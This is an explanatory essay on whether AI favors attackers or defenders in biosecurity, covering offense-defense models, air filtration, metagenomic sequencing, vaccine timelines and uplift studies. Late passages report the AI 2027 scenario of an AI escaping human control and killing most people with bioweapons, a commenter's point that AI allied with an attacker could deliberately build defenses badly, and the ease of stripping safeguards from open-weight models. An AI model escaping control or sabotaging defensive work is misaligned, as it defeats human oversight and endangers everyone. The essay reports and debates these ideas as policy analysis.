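A software company may survive several undiscovered flaws, but one gap in biological defenses could be enough for a pandemic. If there are 1,500 pathogens and each side invests an effort of 1,485, defenders cover 99 percent of the attack surface, but the attacker can still expect about 15 gaps, down from a peak of 375. Agent-specific defense would therefore have to cover almost every pathogen before the later, defensive phase of the model made people much safer from the worst attacks.

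Real attackers and defenders also spend very different amounts. Suppose a small group can use only one pathogen, chosen at random, and defenders have covered 1,350. The group still has a 10 percent chance of finding a gap, even though the defenders have put in 1,350 times as much effort. If there were four routes to cover instead, defenders could close every gap with four times the group's effort, but each unit of effort would be much more expensive.

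The model also has a single round, in which both sides commit everything at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but they have not explored this in depth. In a pandemic, the pathogen multiplies and can evolve after release, while defenders can identify it and then concentrate on one disease instead of 1,500. The outcome depends on which side moves faster, but the formula has no term for time.

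Contagion can also make an imperfect defense sufficient. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three, blocking a little more than two-thirds of transmission will end the outbreak, although some people will still fall ill. In this respect, disease is closer to the invasion model, where half a unit of troops at each point was enough, than to the software model, where a defender either finds a flaw or misses it.

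### Technology as added investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can shift the balance between attack and defense. It can create a new kind of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks. It can change what a given investment achieves, as machine guns did for armies. Or it can act like added investment on both sides, an effect they think analysts have neglected. AI enters the model in this third way, since a tool that finds software flaws twice as fast has the same effect as twice the effort.

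Whether such a tool helps attackers depends on how much the two sides are already doing. In the example with 1,500 pathogens, AI that doubled each side's effort from 50 to 100 would raise the expected number of gaps from 48 to 93. If it doubled each side's effort from 750 to 1,500, the number would fall from 375 to zero. Moulange similarly argues, without using the model, that tools that help both sides equally are not enough to improve biological defense now, because attackers already have the advantage.

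AI may also change the size of the attack surface. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cybersecurity, cites Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help them design systems with fewer weaknesses. Engineered pathogens would similarly enlarge the biological attack surface. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that automated tools might lead attackers and defenders to find the same software flaws, which would favor defense. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

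Defenders might also get better tools before attackers do, as Moulange recommends. If AI doubled only the defenders' effort, from 50 pathogens to 100, the attacker would expect about 47 gaps instead of 48. With four routes, doubling it from 2 routes to 4 would close the one remaining gap. A head start therefore helps defenders far more if their protection works against many pathogens at once.

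## Whether defenders gain more from scale and AI

Defenders could plausibly get such a head start. They have more money and equipment than attackers, can lawfully use the best AI systems, and hold data that attackers lack. Steph Guerra of RAND points out in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that drug and biotechnology companies keep many of their biological tools and datasets to themselves. People who think scale and AI favor defenders cite these advantages, and add that some defenses work against any pathogen and that AI speeds up the design of vaccines, drugs and tests.

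### Who gets the best models first

AI companies can widen the defenders' lead by choosing who may use their strongest biological models. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. A month later it started Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access to the model for vetted developers working on protective projects. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the program's partners, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses AI and simulation to help design and evaluate medical countermeasures. Because the announcement describes plans and partners, it is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of the program's results.

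Defenders gain from working within the law. For example, a company that sells DNA can screen both the order and the customer. As an FBI agent, Edward You helped prepare the US government's 2010 guidance on such screening. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the group did much more to list dangerous sequences than to understand customers' intentions. He argues that AI's protective uses deserve at least as much attention as its dangers.

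Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a more demanding version of defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for speeding up protective technologies without giving more power to central authorities, because they are often a source of risk themselves. OpenAI's program fits the first aim better than the second, since a single company decides whom to trust. Air filters fit both, because they protect everyone in the room regardless of who is in charge.

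### Defenses that do not depend on the pathogen

Ord singles out two such technologies in *The Precipice Revisited*. The first is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Ord argues that if Chinese doctors had used it in 2019, they would have seen at once that they were dealing with a new relative of SARS. Sequencing wastewater this way could reveal an unfamiliar sequence growing exponentially before anyone has symptoms.

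The second is cleaner indoor air. Ord was struck by how little COVID-19 spread on planes, even when an infected person sat nearby, and he credits much of this to their ventilation and filters. Offices and schools could install similar systems, or lamps that kill germs with a band of ultraviolet light that may be safe for skin and eyes. These would work from the first day of an outbreak, require little effort from the public, and reduce colds and flu between outbreaks.

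He also says that research on these technologies "isn't dual use," because it systematically helps defense. This claim is most convincing for filters and lamps, since research on them doesn't help an attacker learn how to make a pathogen. Sequencing is less clear-cut because it produces biological data, and Guerra worries about how much such data is freely available. A state with very clean buildings might also be less afraid of its own weapon coming back across the border, as in the example of Countryland's walls.

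In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates how much these defenses could cut transmission. He guesses that better air could cut it fourfold, that people who learn of an infection immediately and quarantine could cut it threefold, and that a simple boost to airway immunity could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would give an 18-fold reduction, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so his claim holds only near the top of his range.

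The 18-fold figure also depends on nearly everyone adopting all three measures. If half of transmission takes place in homes and other places without better air, the fourfold cut shrinks to 1.6-fold, and the total reduction falls to about 7-fold. Measles would keep spreading, but a disease that passes from each case to three others would still die out even with this partial coverage.

Even partial coverage is expensive. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for improving the air in all public buildings in the United States. One participant guesses that less than 10 percent of the country's transmission happens in these buildings. If that is right, cutting transmission in them by three quarters would reduce the national total by less than 8 percent.

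The expense may still be worthwhile. Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent. If the chance is 1 percent a year and such a pandemic would cost the United States $18 trillion, as COVID-19 is said to have done, the expected loss is $180 billion a year. An upgrade that averted a tenth of this loss, or $18 billion a year, would pay for itself in about 7 to 23 years, not counting the colds and flu it prevented. But Moulange's figure is a judgment about something that has never happened, and the one-tenth reduction is an assumption.

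### The race between spread and response

Ord writes that before COVID-19, vaccines typically took decades to develop and the fastest had taken ten years. The first COVID-19 vaccine to win approval after full trials took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days, a goal it calls the 100 Days Mission. OpenAI has given CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind.

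Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 infections, and the number doubles every 5 days if nothing limits the spread. After 100 days, there will be about 105 million infections (100 × 2^20). If cleaner air and early isolation stretch the doubling time to 20 days, there will be 3,200 (100 × 2^5).

In the fast outbreak, even a 100-day vaccine arrives after the disease has reached every continent. A 326-day vaccine is useless, since the number of infections given by the formula exceeds the world's population around day 131. In the slow outbreak, infections grow to about 8 million by day 326, so getting the vaccine at day 100 prevents nearly all of them. Faster vaccines and slower spread each make the other more useful, and Ord similarly describes other measures as ways to gain time until vaccines arrive.

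Defenders are in a somewhat worse position than the illustration suggests. The 100 days start when scientists identify the threat, not when the first person falls ill, and in the fast outbreak infections double for every 5 days it goes unnoticed. Once a vaccine is ready, it still has to reach billions of people.

In Buterin's optimistic fictional scenario for 2042, wastewater monitoring catches most outbreaks early, filters slow the rest, and pocket air testers can recognize a new virus a day after scientists sequence it. A disease that might have been five times worse than COVID-19 disappears within two months, although only 60 percent of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home. Each of these defenses depends on equipment that people installed before the outbreak.

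### What AI gives attackers

Attackers can use AI too. The first widely noticed evidence that it might replace some tacit knowledge came in early 2025 from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Experts scored 22 percent on questions in fields where they claimed expertise. Teams of experts scored about 40 percent, and Moulange told Wiblin that OpenAI's best model scored about 45 percent. Moulange concedes that the test cannot measure physical skills, such as handling a pipette.

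Newer models have kept this lead. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) cite an evaluation of OpenAI's much later GPT-6 Astra as evidence that AI troubleshoots laboratory work better than experts do.

Answering questions well is different from making a person more capable, an effect researchers call uplift. They measure it by comparing people with and without AI help. In January 2026, Moulange said that most studies of novices had found little uplift. Anthropic's studies of biologists with doctorates found little uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a meaningful amount from Claude 4 Opus, and nearly enough from Claude 4.5 Opus to cross the company's critical threshold. By July, Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reported controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger work with AI help.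 Newer models may be helping people whom older ones could not, or the people in these trials may have known more than the novices in the earlier studies.

Moulange thinks people with intermediate skill gain most from AI, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. AI raises a novice's chance at each step from 20 to 40 percent, a trained scientist's from 80 to 90, and a top specialist's from 98 to 99. The novice's chance of finishing rises from one in ten million to about one in ten thousand, the trained scientist's from 11 to 35 percent, and the specialist's from 82 to 90 percent. In absolute terms, the trained scientist gains more than 2,000 times as much as the novice, so novices would add as much to the danger only if more than 2,000 of them tried for every trained scientist who did. In Ord's growing pool, people with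 no training may therefore matter less than the many who have some.

Companies can refuse dangerous requests only while they run the model themselves. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic could look for these requests because they went through its own systems. If the same people had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, no company would have seen their requests.

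Moulange calls the safeguards on open-weight models fragile because users can remove them with modest further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a stronger safeguard. He estimates that overcoming it now takes hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, but expects that to fall to thousands within two years. Most specialized biological AI tools are already open. Programs such as Rosalind Biodefense can therefore give defenders a lead, but probably a temporary one, and its value depends on whether they use the time to build lasting defenses.

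### After the design

AI can now help design drugs. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, which Axios calls an important step in drug development. But binding is only an early step, and a drug still has to prove safe and effective in people. Anthropic expects this kind of research ability to speed up new treatments, but warns that without strong safeguards it could also help people develop biological weapons.

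Faster design therefore moves the bottleneck to later stages. Suppose a vaccine takes 60 days to design and 240 days to test and manufacture. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls only from 300 days to 246. Halving the testing and manufacturing time instead would cut the total to 180 days.

For the COVID-19 vaccines, even instant design would have saved little of the 326 days. Without today's AI, Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's sequence becoming public, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the remaining time. AI could still help by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail, or by planning trials and production. OpenAI's plan for this work, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), concedes that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems and public trust.

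Scharfman and Strahle conclude that AI speeds up offense significantly more than defense, because physical defenses do not improve at the pace of computing, while AI laboratory assistance might. Attackers also face physical limits. Moulange points out that even a superintelligent AI would need DNA, a laboratory and probably people to work in it. But an attacker needs only one laboratory, while defenders have to equip millions of buildings, so the same delay at each site adds up to a longer total delay for defenders.

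The dispute is sharpest over *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, an AI that has escaped human control kills most people with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary powers but leaves everyone else with roughly the capabilities they have today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by then, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

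In the discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but doubts that a rival with a trustworthy AI would be close enough behind to do it. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that in the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems allied with the attacker would develop the defensive technology and could deliberately do it badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says that societies seldom build defenses beforehand and did not invest massively in them even after COVID-19. His point applies equally to human attackers. Ord, who is more hopeful about the technology, was also disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent after that pandemic.

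Tom Davidson replies to Kokotajlo that being six months behind in AI matters less if physical installation takes years. However, slow construction would not help people who had yet to start building.

Buterin's case for defenders depends partly on having enough time. The criticism of defensive acceleration that he finds most compelling is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before protective technology is ready. He therefore also considers ways to slow AI, including the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

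### Turning tools into defenses

Moulange supports defensive acceleration but thinks favoring defense is unusually hard in biology, because tools that help both sides equally, such as protein design, leave attackers ahead. He therefore wants governments to choose technologies that help defenders specifically. He gives high priority to forensic methods, because an attacker who expects investigators to trace a pathogen to its source has reason to fear punishment. This should work best against states, since a group that wants to kill everyone, or whose members expect to die, has much less to fear.

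Choosing the right technology is only part of developing a vaccine. Moulange complains that many papers promise a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development, but nobody checks whether vaccine developers need it or can use it. A good design also does not guarantee a product. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

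He also doubts that defenders have the best access to AI. Government computer systems are slow to change, and he knows academics who went without the stronger reasoning models for months because they did not have the most expensive subscriptions. He wants defenders to get new models first, and wants randomized trials of how much AI helps them. Researchers have concentrated on how AI helps potential attackers, so nobody can yet directly compare how much each side gains. OpenAI promises in its plan to measure both.

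RAND's 2026 work is mostly about what governments and companies would have to build. A report led by Guerra proposes nine measures, which Axios groups into managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. Guerra told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, and called for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches." She would let legitimate scientists use the most easily misused biological data while restricting everyone else's access.

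Several defensive measures together can provide protection that none could provide alone. If each of nine measures independently halved an attacker's chance of success, together they would stop all but 1 in 512 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. If attempts also rose a thousandfold, as in the earlier example of a million capable people, the number of successes would still roughly double. But the measures are unlikely to be independent, because an open-weight model that could replace a skilled adviser would weaken several of them at once.

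*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), an article in RAND's catalog, lists more specific measures, including better monitoring for outbreaks, better methods of tracing their source, AI agents that work on biosecurity, and enforcement of existing rules on materials and equipment. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty-two specialists at a RAND workshop in January also drew up possible measures, identified what each would depend on and how it might fail, and sketched plans for carrying them out.

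Money for biosecurity may be short. CGSR (2026), from a security research center at Lawrence Livermore, describes a workshop whose organizers asked how to strengthen American biosecurity with "fewer resources and authorities." In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) nevertheless treats public health preparedness as a deterrent as well as a response, which gives governments a reason to pay for it before an outbreak. She urges them to build the layers of defense before AI-enabled weapons have been shown to work.
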